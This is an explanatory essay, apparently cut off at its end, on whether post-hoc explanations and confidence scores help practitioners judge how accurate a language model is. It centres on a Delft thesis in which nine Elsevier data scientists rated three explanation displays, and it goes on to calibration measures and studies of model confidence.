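# Do post-hoc explanations help practitioners judge how accurate a language model is?

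## What there is to judge: one output, overall accuracy, and the model's behaviour

A post-hoc explanation is information, produced after an AI model's training, that is meant to show why the model gave a particular output. Researchers have devised many kinds for large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. People who build products on LLMs want to use explanations to find out how often a model is right and which of its outputs are wrong. There is some doubt about whether explanations help with this. In *Developing a user-centered explainability tool to support the NLP Data Scientist*, Nelen (2024) showed three kinds of explanation to nine data scientists at the publisher Elsevier, who rated all three poorly as guides to accuracy.

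For example, a data scientist at a scientific publisher might want to label tens of thousands of article abstracts by whether they report a clinical trial. They write a prompt, which is an instruction asking a language model to answer "yes" or "no", then add an abstract and read the reply. They must decide whether to use the model on all of the abstracts.

### How the model produces a label, and what can explain it

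A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software running the model picks one token, adds it to the text, and repeats the computation on the longer text. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) traces this prediction of words from their context to the statistical models of the 1980s.

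For the abstract labeller, the computation might assign a probability of 0.83 to "yes", 0.15 to "no" and 0.02 to all other tokens combined (these figures are invented). Some systems always pick the most probable token. Others draw at random in proportion to the probabilities, so the same abstract can be labelled "yes" on one run and "no" on another. Many current models write out reasoning by the same process before they reach the answer.

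The 0.83 is the probability that the next token is "yes", which need not equal the probability that the abstract reports a trial. Calibration is how closely the two agree, and measuring it requires checking answers.

Nor does the number give a reason. A small decision tree displays its own rules, so a reader can follow them from input to output. A language model typically has billions of numerical parameters, and nobody can read its reasons off those. Hence the secondary methods that practitioners apply to the finished model. Some of them aim at the model as a whole, but the four kinds that matter here each concern a single output:

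- A certainty display is a colour, number or phrase showing how probable or confident the model rates its own output, such as a green "yes" for 0.83.
- Feature attribution gives each part of the input a score for how much it raised or lowered the model's output score, so that "placebo" might stand out in the abstract.
- A contrastive explanation shows why the model gave one output rather than a named alternative, here "yes" rather than "no".
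- A written justification is prose, usually from a language model, that gives reasons for an answer.

### Correctness, accuracy and behaviour

The data scientist can ask three different things about the labeller, and studies of explanations often run them together.

Is this output correct? One abstract carries the label "yes", and a competent reader can settle whether it reports a trial.

How often is the model correct on this task? This is its accuracy: the share of labels that are right, over the abstracts the publisher will really process and under a fixed definition of a trial. (Does the protocol of a planned trial count? Somebody has to decide before anyone can measure.)

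The model's behaviour is the label it will give to a new abstract, or to the same abstract after an editor cuts a sentence, whether or not that label is right.

The decision to deploy depends mostly on the model's overall accuracy. The correctness of individual labels matters afterwards, when someone has to choose which ones to send to a human checker. The model's behaviour matters when the data scientist edits the prompt or the publisher buys a journal in a new field.

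An answer to one of these questions leaves the others open. Suppose a model answers "no" every time it is asked whether an abstract reports a trial. Anyone who knows this can predict its next output without error, but not its accuracy, which depends on how many abstracts report trials. If one in ten does, the model is 90% accurate even though it misses every trial. Overall accuracy also doesn't identify which outputs are wrong. A model that is 95% accurate on 20,000 abstracts produces about 1,000 wrong labels, and they could be anywhere in the set. Nor is one correct label strong evidence of high accuracy, since even a model that is only 60% accurate labels most abstracts correctly.

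*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) drew an early version of this distinction, between trusting a prediction enough to act on it and trusting a model to behave reasonably once deployed. It also described a classifier that was accurate but behaved badly. The classifier sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and got 94% right on messages held back from training. An explanation of one of its outputs showed that it relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The shortcut would fail on messages from elsewhere. The abstract labeller could have a similar flaw. If it says "yes" whenever an abstract contains a form of the word "randomise", it may do well on a sample of drug studies but mislabel papers about Mendelian randomisation,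 a method that analyses genetic data and involves no trial.

That classifier was simple, but high accuracy is an imperfect guide to the next output of current language models too. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 prompts that people find easy, grouped into families of four closely related tasks. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then required a model to get all four tasks in a family right on four tries each, or sixteen correct answers in total, and the same five models did so for 85.8% of families on average. Among the twelve best models, most families with any failure had just one failing prompt, and the model solved the other three every time. These rates don't predict how well models label abstracts, because Kelly and colleagues had selected prompts that some model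 had already failed, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images. They do show that a person who has seen a model fail on one input knows little about how it will do on a closely related one.

Simulatability is a person's ability to predict a model's output. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested it in two forms, neither of which requires anyone to know the right answer. In forward simulation, people predict the output for a new input. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input, the model's output and an explanation, and predict what the model will do when the input changes.

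In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed 28 volunteers yes-or-no questions such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" with GPT-4's answers, and asked what the model would reply to an altered version of each question. The instructions told the volunteers to predict the model's answer, not to give their own view of the truth. After the volunteers also saw the model's written explanation, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, while the share of correct predictions rose from 61.4% to 63.4%. With so few volunteers, the two-point gain could easily be noise, but the rise in confidence is out of proportion to it either way. Even if the explanations had enabled the volunteers to predict every reply, they would still not have learned which of GPT-4's answers were true.

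*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) measured how well the same people understood a model and caught its mistakes. Participants saw the features of a New York apartment and guessed what price the model would predict. They then saw the model's price, rated how confident they were that it was right, and gave their own estimate. The model was a linear regression, a weighted sum of features. Each participant saw a version with either two or eight features, and only some saw the weights. The predictions were the same for everyone.

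Participants who saw the weights of the two-feature model predicted its output best. But when the model priced the last apartment, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms, much too high, their own estimates stayed closer to the bad price than those of participants who could not see the weights. A second experiment with lower prices gave the same result. In a fourth experiment, a note pointing out that the apartment was unusual nearly eliminated the difference, which suggests that people busy with the weights had overlooked the odd layout. A regression with visible weights is very different from a language model with a post-hoc explanation, so the size of the effect may not carry over. But the experiments show that how well people predict a model's output cannot be used as a measure of how well they catch its errors.

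### Practitioners and end users

An end user usually sees one answer at a time and has to accept or reject it. A practitioner, meaning someone who builds, tests or maintains a system based on a language model, has other options. Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*, interviewed 19 practitioners in fields from healthcare to legal services. Most used an existing model through its provider's interface rather than training their own. They had to evaluate a whole product, including the prompt, the user interface and any search system that feeds documents to the model.

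In *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (Lee and Kahng, 2025), five practitioners described collecting cases where the system fails, editing the prompt, testing again, and finding new failures. One had spent two months adjusting prompts and said that accuracy rose, but "at some point we just had to settle". The data scientist with the abstracts can work in the same way. A qualified reader can label 300 abstracts by hand, and the share that the model labels the same way is an estimate of its accuracy. The data scientist can repeat the comparison after changing the prompt, but someone who sees only a single "yes" beside one abstract can't estimate accuracy or tell whether a new prompt improved it.

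The two groups also want different information. In the interviews for *Understanding Stakeholders' Perceptions and Needs Across the LLM Supply Chain* (2024), developers and quality assessors often mentioned technical matters such as the confidence of a prediction, while every end user wanted to know who had created the model.

Most experiments on how people judge AI output nevertheless tested lay users. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of whether people rely on AI advice when they should, and 20 of them had recruited lay people or crowd workers. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also used lay participants. These results have little bearing on how practitioners compare two prompts over hundreds of outputs, which lay participants never had to do. They are more relevant when a practitioner has to judge a single output in an unfamiliar subject.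 Nelen assumes that data scientists who work on text know machine learning but may lack knowledge of the field they are building for. A data scientist without medical training who reads a cardiology abstract is close to a lay reader.

### Measuring how well people judge outputs

In a typical experiment, a person accepts or rejects each output, and the researcher knows which outputs are correct. Three measures summarise the result: the share of correct outputs the person accepted, the share of incorrect outputs the person accepted (false acceptances), and overall judging accuracy, which is the share of all outputs the person judged correctly.

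The table uses invented counts. The model has labelled 100 abstracts, 80 correctly and 20 incorrectly, and three people go through the labels.

| Person | Correct outputs accepted (of 80) | Incorrect outputs accepted (of 20) | Judged rightly (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 80 (100%) | 20 (100%) | 80 (80%) |
| Flips a coin | 40 (50%) | 10 (50%) | 50 (50%) |
| Reads with some skill | 64 (80%) | 4 (20%) | 80 (80%) |

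The person who accepts everything judges every correct output correctly but misses every error. Their overall judging accuracy is still 80%, the same as the skilled reader's. The publisher gets more reliable labels from the skilled reader, because 64 of the 68 labels that reader accepted are right (94%), compared with 80% for the person who accepts everything. The gap between the acceptance rates for correct and incorrect outputs is a better sign of skill than overall accuracy. It is 60 percentage points for the skilled reader and zero for the other two.

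Even the skilled reader, though, has not measured the model's accuracy. Using the reader's 68 acceptances as an estimate would give 68%, but the true figure is 80%.

A formula shows why overall judging accuracy can mislead. Let *a* be the model's accuracy, *h* the share of correct outputs accepted and *f* the share of incorrect outputs accepted. Then

judging accuracy = *a* × *h* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *f*).

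Suppose a new display makes people trust the model more, whether it is right or wrong, so that *h* and *f* both rise by *d*. Judging accuracy changes by *d* × (2*a* − 1), which is a gain whenever the model is right more than half the time. People can therefore score better without getting any better at telling correct outputs from incorrect ones.

Something close to this happened in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026). The study asked 240 people with some experience of used cars, none of them dealers, whether asking prices were reasonable. They received advice from the language model GPT-5.1, on cases chosen so that exactly 75% of the advice was correct. One group saw only the overall verdict, while another also saw separate verdicts from the photographs and the specifications, with written reasons for each. The first group accepted 67.8% of the correct advice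 and 56.2% of the incorrect advice, while the second accepted 77.4% and 64.6%. Judging accuracy was 61.8% in the first group and 66.9% in the second. By the formula, a uniform nine-point rise in acceptance would produce 4.5 points of that 5.1-point difference. The difference on incorrect advice may be chance, as the experiment's four groups did not differ significantly there, but nothing suggests that the fuller display made errors easier to spot. Accepting all the advice would have given an accuracy of 75%, higher than any group's.

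Researchers often call accepting a wrong output "over-reliance" and rejecting a correct one "under-reliance". Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 16 reported the accuracy of people's final decisions, 13 over-reliance and 8 under-reliance. If a study reports only decision accuracy, readers cannot tell whether an explanation made people more discerning or only more willing to agree.

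## The study of nine data scientists at Elsevier

In a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology from July 2024, Nelen collected data scientists' opinions of explanations but took none of these measurements. To design an explanation tool for people who build products on language models, Nelen interviewed six data scientists about their work, built a prototype, and had nine data scientists try it. The poor ratings for accuracy come from a questionnaire the nine filled in afterwards.

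### How the interviewees evaluated models

Nelen talked with 14 Elsevier employees to decide whom the tool was for, and chose data scientists who specialise in text. Six of them, from three teams, then gave interviews of about 45 minutes each. All had at least two years' experience in data science. They used language models mostly for long-established tasks such as classifying documents, extracting names and summarising, but they also mentioned newer uses such as chatbots.

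None of the six used explanations when they worked with language models. The more experienced ones had used them with older kinds of machine learning, and one had shown stakeholders which inputs mattered most to a model. With language models, they seemed to accept not knowing how the model reached its output. One said "there is no real demand from stakeholders" as long as the performance is good. Others had not kept up with the techniques, or saw no good use for them.

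For classification, the data scientists looked at precision, recall and F1. For the abstract labeller, precision is the share of the model's "yes" labels that are right, recall is the share of real trials that the model labels "yes", and F1 combines the two in one number. They also looked at business metrics such as cost and customer satisfaction. For generated text they had BLEU and ROUGE, which measure how much an output's wording overlaps with a reference text, but they admitted that a good measure was hard to define, so they also asked subject experts to read outputs and say what needed to improve.

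Evaluation was difficult even with these methods. One interviewee had compared several models, found all the outputs correct, and still had to decide which model was better. Another had seen ChatGPT behave quite differently from one version to the next. Several said that error analysis (working out where a model went wrong and what to change) took a lot of time. It often required knowledge of the subject, and the companies that sell access to their models disclose little about how those models produce their outputs.

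Nelen asked the interviewees to imagine that language models came with explanations. They thought explanations might help them write better prompts, analyse errors and assess a model's strengths and weaknesses. The prototype was meant to test whether existing techniques could do this.

### HELMET and its three displays

The prototype is called HELMET (Human-Evaluated large Language Model Explainability Tool). Its Python package loads a model, runs prompts and computes explanations. A web application lists past runs, displays the explanations and shows two runs side by side. HELMET works with open models, whose parameters anyone can download, because its techniques need access to a model's internals. The interviewees often preferred closed models such as OpenAI's, which performed better and were easier to set up.

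The certainty display coloured each output token green, orange or red, for high, medium or low certainty. Users could move the thresholds between the bands but saw no percentages. Nelen prints the stored record of one run in which GPT-2, a small early model, continued "Can you stop the dog from" with "urch". The record gives a certainty of 0.20, which the display would have shown only as a colour.

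The attribution display highlighted words in the prompt. When the user hovered over an output token, the colours showed which parts of the prompt had raised or lowered that token's score. Clicking froze the colours. This display, too, left out the underlying numbers.

For the contrastive display, the user typed in a token that the model had not produced, and HELMET highlighted the parts of the prompt that had favoured the model's choice over this alternative. HELMET could do this only for the first token of the output. That is enough for a model that labels text "yes" or "no", since the first token is the whole answer. In a longer reply, the first token may be a word like "The", and contrasting it with "A" is of little use.

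HELMET did not include written justifications. Nelen considered chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning, but rejected it because experiments had shown that this reasoning can contradict the model's output. Nelen also left out displays of attention weights, which a model uses to relate tokens to one another, because researchers disagree about whether those weights reveal what drives a prediction. The thesis therefore reports ratings for certainty, attribution and contrast, but not for prose explanations, the kind chatbot users now see most.

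### The sessions and the fairness task

Nine data scientists from three teams at Elsevier tried HELMET: an intern, four data scientists, three senior data scientists and a principal data scientist. All had experience with language models. They watched an introductory video and worked through an example with Nelen. They created a project, loaded a model, gave it prompts and explored the explanations. Each session took about 25 minutes. Afterwards they filled in three questionnaires, one on the explanations, one on how HELMET would fit into their work and one on how easy it was to use.

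The participants had to judge from the explanations whether the model was fair. The prompts came from *DecodingTrust* (2023), a collection of tests of how trustworthy GPT models are. Nelen expected the explanations to reveal bias by highlighting the parts of a prompt that caused it. The thesis describes the task as simpler than data scientists' actual work and unrelated to it. The task was meant to get participants to interact with the explanations, and it did not matter whether they solved it.

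Fairness is also a different property from accuracy, as the measures in *DecodingTrust* show. One of them, the demographic parity difference, is the gap between two groups in how often the model makes a positive prediction:

parity difference = | P(positive prediction, given group 1) − P(positive prediction, given group 2) |

Suppose a model predicts who earns a high income, and it picks 30% of the men and 30% of the women (invented figures). The difference between the two rates is zero whether or not it picked the right people. Because this measure doesn't depend on the correct answers, *DecodingTrust* also uses the equalized odds difference, which compares the groups' rates of true and false positives. The paper reports accuracy separately. A participant in the sessions could form a view on bias without considering how often the model was right.

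In the questionnaire on explanations, participants rated eight statements for each display, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The statement about accuracy was "This explanation of the LLM shows me how accurate the LLM is." The other seven were about whether the explanation helped the participant understand how the model works, was satisfying, had enough detail, seemed complete, told them how to use the model, was useful to their goals, and let them judge when to trust the model.

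### The Explanation Satisfaction Scale

The eight statements make up the Explanation Satisfaction Scale from *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018). Hoffman and colleagues define satisfaction as how far users feel that an explanation has made a system clear to them. A high score therefore means that users feel they understand the system, but they may be mistaken.

Hoffman and colleagues drew nine initial statements from psychological research on explanation. At a meeting of explanation researchers sponsored by DARPA, a research agency of the US military, 35 people judged whether each statement was essential, useful or unnecessary for measuring satisfaction. Many found the statement that an explanation "contains irrelevant details" confusing, and removing it left eight.

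Hoffman and colleagues then checked whether good explanations scored higher on the scale than bad ones. Eight students and junior researchers rated explanations of how cruise control works, how computers predict hurricanes, and how mobile phones find directions. Experts had written the good explanations, and the researchers wrote the bad ones, which were sparse and partly wrong. The good explanations scored much higher on average, but with so few raters the difference was only marginally significant.

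Neither check compared people's ratings with what they knew. The accuracy statement is in the scale because people at the meeting thought it was part of satisfaction. Nobody tested whether people who agree with the statement can tell how accurate a system is.

Hoffman and colleagues intended the scale to be used alongside separate methods for measuring how well users understand a system, whether they trust it appropriately, and how well they perform with it. They proposed that satisfying explanations improve performance, but as a hypothesis to test. Five years later, in *Measures for explainable AI*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023) still listed satisfaction, understanding, trust and performance as separate things to assess.

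There is good reason to distinguish users' satisfaction with an explanation from its usefulness. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) compared explanations that people could act on with "placebic" ones, which have the form of an explanation but little useful content. User satisfaction did not differ significantly. The satisfaction scale is still used, including its statement about accuracy. All participants in *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) filled in a version of the same eight statements.

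### How the participants rated the displays

Nelen charts the responses and describes the main patterns in words. Participants were positive about all three displays overall, especially about how well the displays helped them understand how the model works. The accuracy statement scored relatively low for all three.

| Display | Stronger ratings | Weaker ratings | What participants asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
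| Certainty | Understanding the model; knowing when to trust it | Detail; completeness; accuracy | Percentages; one value per sentence or output |
| Attribution | Understanding the model | Completeness; accuracy | The numbers behind the colours; a single combined value; no stop words (such as "the") |
| Contrastive | Understanding the model; knowing how to use it | Satisfaction; accuracy | Contrasts for later tokens; suggested alternatives |

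Some requests suggest that participants wanted something closer to a measurement. Commenting on the certainty colours, one said "One value would be more intuitive" and proposed averaging over a sentence or a whole output. Another wanted to know what problem the certainty display was meant to solve. An average would still describe the model's confidence rather than its accuracy.

Nelen argues that the low accuracy rating for the certainty display is reasonable because uncertainty "does not give any insights into the accuracy". The opinions of nine participants can't establish that. The only way to find out whether a model's probabilities are higher for right answers than for wrong ones is to compare them with checked answers.

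The same display did well on trust, which Nelen explains by saying that people find it easier to trust a more confident model. The trust statement is also about *when* to rely on the model, which someone can decide case by case, while the accuracy statement is about the model as a whole. If the certainty display marked 17,000 of the publisher's 20,000 labels green and 3,000 red, a data scientist could accept the green labels and read the abstracts behind the red ones. They could find that rule helpful without knowing what share of the green labels is right. If 15% of the green labels were wrong, they would accept 2,550 wrong labels and have no way of noticing.

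Responses to the questionnaire about work habits were more favourable. All nine participants agreed that HELMET fitted into their workflow, seven said it made troubleshooting easier, and eight said it would help with error analysis and improving prompts. One of those eight mentioned the trial-and-error phase of adjusting a prompt, and another participant thought that attribution could show which parts of a question influence the answer.

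That result fits poorly with the thesis's conclusion that the explanations did not make error analysis actionable. The wording of the question may account for some of the difference, because it covered the whole tool. HELMET also saves every prompt with its settings and output and lets users compare two runs, which helps with error analysis even if the user ignores every explanation. The displays may also have helped participants notice something odd in an output without showing them what to do about it. When Nelen asked whether HELMET had changed their opinion of explanations for language models, some participants were more aware of the possibilities, while others thought it was a nice package that would not help them much.

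### From low ratings to a claim about accuracy

Participants did not have to estimate the model's accuracy or identify its wrong outputs, so Nelen could not compare their ratings with how often they accepted correct and incorrect outputs. People can overestimate or underestimate how much they have learned from a display. One data scientist might disagree that the colours show accuracy but still catch more errors with them, because a red token makes them reread the sentence, while another might agree and catch none. Hong and Roth's volunteers became much more confident after reading explanations but barely better at predicting GPT-4's replies. Nelen acknowledges that the evidence consists of participants' own evaluations, and recommends that future studies measure performance against a baseline.

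Every participant used all three displays, and no group worked with the plain outputs alone, so the ratings can't show whether the displays helped. A group without explanations might have felt even less able to judge accuracy, which would mean the displays helped a little. It might also have felt more able, because its members would have spent the 25 minutes reading what the model wrote.

Unfamiliarity with HELMET may also have lowered some ratings. Participants said several times during the sessions that it was hard to learn, and their answers to the usability questionnaire suggested the same. With more practice, they might have found uses for the displays that they missed in a first session. Despite the difficulty, they still felt that they understood the model better.

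Bias is also likely, but it mostly favours the displays. All the participants knew the background of the thesis. They worked at the company that hosted it, and they had gone through the example with the person who built the tool. Nelen warns that they may have given the answers they thought were wanted, and tried to limit this by urging them to respond honestly and by not telling them about some parts of the development. The questionnaire itself added to the problem. All eight statements are favourable to the explanation, so a person who tends to agree with statements will give it good marks throughout. (The one statement that would have worked the other way was the confusing one about irrelevant details.)

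These biases are a reason to discount the good ratings for understanding, but they do not explain the poor ratings for accuracy, which participants gave all three displays despite being inclined to favor the project. The poor ratings are therefore more believable than the good ones. Differences between the displays deserve little weight, however, because with nine participants a single changed answer moves a share by 11 percentage points.

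The wording also makes the low ratings unsurprising. The statement is about the model's overall accuracy, but each display concerned a single output. An experienced data scientist could have noticed this mismatch without using HELMET. Someone who looked at the colours on hundreds of outputs and checked many of the answers might learn something about accuracy, but mostly from the checking, and a 25-minute session left no time for that.

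So the ratings are weak evidence on whether explanations help people find individual wrong outputs, a related question that is just as important in practice. No statement in the questionnaire covers it. The closest statement is about knowing when to trust the model, and the certainty display did well on that one. The thesis does not prove that explanations are useless for spotting errors.

### The call for quantitative metrics

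Nelen writes that it "could be concluded" from the accuracy ratings that a full assessment of a language model's accuracy and performance requires "explanations or quantitative metrics". The participants had just rated three explanations, so "explanations" presumably means other, better ones.

Participants in the study did not rate an accuracy score alongside the three displays, so we don't know whether they would have found one more informative. The fairness tests in *DecodingTrust* have correct answers, so Nelen could have shown some participants the model's accuracy on those tests, then asked all participants to estimate how well it would do on new prompts.

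The case for metrics is simpler and needs no user study, because the direct way to learn a model's accuracy is to check its outputs and count the correct ones. This argument is convincing when each output is plainly right or wrong, as with the abstract labels, but the interviews suggest that metrics alone are not enough. The six interviewees already had precision, recall and F1, and evaluation was still among their main difficulties, partly because they had no satisfactory score for generated text and partly because a score didn't show why the model had failed.

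A score alone also doesn't show whether it is high enough. Hoffman and colleagues illustrate this with surgeons. A success rate below 90% would be worrying for a specialist in carpal tunnel syndrome, a common wrist condition, but a spinal surgeon who achieved 90% would seem extraordinary. The publisher must likewise decide whether 95% is good enough for its abstracts, which depends on what happens to the wrong labels.

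Nelen's suggestions for future research include developing a new technique that would offer insight into accuracy beyond what current metrics provide, and adding more metrics to HELMET. Nelen did not propose giving up on explanations, and practitioners may well want both explanations and metrics. The eight practitioners in a later Delft thesis, Beekman's *Diagnosing Failure Patterns in Large Language Models* (2026), wanted both, and they began with a baseline evaluation before combining metrics with explanations.

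### The age of the results

The largest model in the thesis had 7 billion parameters, which was small even in 2024. Nelen noticed informally that explanations made more sense when the model performed better, and suggested repeating the work with a model at least ten times the size. Current models are far more capable, and many write out their reasoning before they answer. For those models, a contrastive display that covers only the first token would explain the start of the reasoning, not the answer. Participants who saw the three displays on a current model might well give different ratings for detail, usefulness or trust.

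The accuracy ratings are less likely to change, because each display would still concern a single output, however strong the model.

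## Certainty displays: what a model's confidence says about being right

HELMET coloured each token by its probability, the most direct certainty score available from a language model. Practitioners can compute several others, or ask the model for one. A score could help them by being higher for correct outputs than for incorrect ones, which would show them what to check, or by matching how often the model is right. Many scores do one of these much better than the other.

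### Where the scores come from

The probability of a whole output is the product of its token probabilities. If an output has *n* tokens, and *p*ₜ is the probability of token *t* given the prompt and the tokens before it, then

sequence probability = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ.

No factor is above 1, so long outputs tend to score lower than short ones even when they are just as good. The usual remedy is length normalisation, which takes the *n*th root:

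length-normalised probability = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(1/*n*).

Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability at one position. With *p*(*v*) as the probability of token *v*,

entropy = − Σ *p*(*v*) log₂ *p*(*v*), summed over the vocabulary.

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, and 1 bit when two tokens have half each. It is about 0.75 bits for the abstract labeller, which puts 0.83 on "yes", 0.15 on "no" and 0.02 on everything else (counted as a single token).

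Suppose the publisher also wants a one-sentence summary of each trial. An abstract reports 204 patients, and the model writes "The trial enrolled 240 patients". These are the probabilities, again invented, with each word as one token:

| Token | The | trial | enrolled | 240 | patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.97 |

The sequence probability is 0.53 and the length-normalised probability is 0.88. The wrong number has a probability of 0.92, so a colour display would probably show it in green. The lowest score, 0.70, is on "enrolled", which is fine but scored low because "recruited" or "included" would have done equally well.

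For another abstract, the model correctly writes "Researchers recruited 88 adults", giving the four words probabilities of 0.20, 0.40, 0.95 and 0.75. There are many ways to begin such a sentence, so the first two words get low probabilities. The sequence probability is 0.06 and the length-normalised probability is 0.49. Both scores rank the wrong summary above this correct one.

Programmers face the same problem, as Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) explain in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*. When a model names a new variable, many names would work, so each gets a modest probability. A programmer who sees the low probability may look for a bug that isn't there.

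A practitioner can instead ask the model to state its confidence, as a percentage or in words such as "I'm not sure". This works with any model, but the stated confidence is itself generated text. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) found that responses giving the same answer came with different confidence scores. In a hybrid method, the practitioner shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true or false, and reads the probability the model assigns to "true".

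The last approach is to ask the same question repeatedly and see how often the answers agree. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, used a second model to reduce each response to a short answer, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" fell into one group. The probability of a group is the total probability of all the texts in it, and the group's share of the samples is an estimate of that total. The confidence score is the share of the largest group. Semantic entropy takes account of every group. If *q*(*k*) is the share of group *k*,

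semantic entropy = − Σ *q*(*k*) log₂ *q*(*k*).

If ten summaries of the first abstract give 240 patients seven times, 204 twice and no number once, the confidence is 0.7 and the semantic entropy is about 1.16 bits. Wording no longer affects these figures, because "enrolled 240" and "recruited 240" count as the same answer. But if all ten summaries give 240, the confidence is 1 and the answer is still wrong. Repeated sampling can reveal a guess, but not a mistake the model makes every time.

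### Calibration and discrimination

To measure calibration, a practitioner checks a set of outputs, sorts them into bins by confidence, and compares each bin's average confidence with the share of its outputs that are correct. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of outputs in each bin:

ECE = Σ (*n*_b / *N*) × | accuracy in bin *b* − average confidence in bin *b* |,

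where *n*_b is the number of outputs in bin *b* and *N* is the total. Zero is perfect.

The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct output has a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means every correct output scores higher than every incorrect one. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if correct, 0 if not), so lower is better. It reflects both calibration and discrimination.

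Suppose two models each label 80% of abstracts correctly. One always gives a confidence of 80%, which matches its accuracy but doesn't show which labels are wrong. The other gives 99% when it is right and 95% when it is wrong, so its confidence is too high overall but still distinguishes right labels from wrong ones.

| | Always 80% | 99% if right, 95% if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
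| Average confidence | 80% | 98.2% |
| ECE (bins ten points wide) | 0 | 0.18 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
| Brier score | 0.16 | 0.18 |

A data scientist who knows that the first model is calibrated can read its accuracy from the display, but has no reason to check one label rather than another. The second model got 4,000 of its 20,000 labels wrong, and a cut-off at 97% would send all of those and none of the right ones to a human checker. But someone who read each score as the probability that the label is right would expect only about 360 errors, and a colour display with ordinary thresholds would show every label in green.

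The data scientist needs checked answers to find that cut-off, as well as to learn which kind of model this is. Calibration also depends on the inputs, so a score that is calibrated on drug trials may be badly off for a newly acquired journal. (Methods that estimate accuracy from confidence without checked answers run the same risk.)

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, argue that AUROC is less useful for deployment than calibration because it ignores the size of the confidence scores. They also acknowledge that a model can bring its ECE close to zero by reporting its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer, as the first model above does. Which measure matters more depends on the decision. A good ranking is enough to choose the 1,000 labels most in need of review, but deciding whether 1,000 is enough requires calibrated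 probabilities or a count of the errors in a checked sample.

### How well current models' confidence tracks correctness

In a test on research mathematics, OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra came close to the second pattern, though with a much weaker ranking. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had it list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of resolving, with a probability for each. They removed those that turned out to be already solved or badly posed, leaving 87. The average stated probability was 61.7%, but the model resolved only nine (10.3%). Its ECE was 0.513, and its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by answering "50%" every time.

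Even so, the AUROC was 0.714. The model solved 4 of the 17 conjectures it had given at least a 75% chance of solving, and 5 of the other 70. The forecasts would have helped a mathematician with limited computing time choose which conjectures to try first, but the high ones were far too high. The AUROC is a rough estimate because there were only nine successes, some of which shared a proof strategy. The model also made these forecasts before attempting the problems, whereas a certainty display usually concerns an answer the model has already given.

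In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, three times each, and asked for the probability that each answer was correct. The questions covered spatial puzzles, precise calculation, the exact wording of well-known books, and facts that a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular Madrid kiosk on a certain day. Guessing among the four options with a stated confidence of 25% gives an expected Brier score of 0.1875.

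Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied for the best score, 0.103 (lower is better). A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than guessing at 25%, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small recent model, scored 0.367. Flash-Lite nearly always stated a confidence of either around 25% or above 80%, and it was severely overconfident on the spatial and wording questions. Claude Opus 4.6 used the whole range, was correct more often as its confidence rose, and was, if anything, underconfident. Larger models did better than smaller ones of the same generation. Within the GPT-5 family, the score improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at the standard setting, with no further gain at high effort (0.121).

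The best models' stated confidence was therefore informative on these questions, but a practitioner can't assume the same of a cheaper model from the same company. The ranking may also partly reflect accuracy, because a model can lower its Brier score by getting more answers right as well as by judging its answers better. And results on conjectures and trick questions are weak evidence of how informative a model's confidence would be when it labels abstracts.

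### What post-training and closed interfaces do to the signal

Companies train a language model in two stages. Pre-training teaches it to predict text and produces a base model. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant that follows instructions, often through reinforcement learning, which rewards preferred or correct responses. Base models tend to be well calibrated, but post-training tends to make their calibration worse.

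Nakkiran and colleagues explain why pre-training should bring a model's confidence close to its accuracy. Suppose a base model gives its top answer a 70% probability on each of a group of questions, but only 60% of those answers are right. Lowering those probabilities would improve its predictions of the text. Pre-training rewards better predictions, so it should remove such easy errors, provided that the model can estimate at the start of a response how likely it is to end up at each answer. Post-training has other objectives and does not guarantee this. Even for a base model, the estimate is difficult when the response includes written-out reasoning, because the answer depends on steps that the model has not yet produced.

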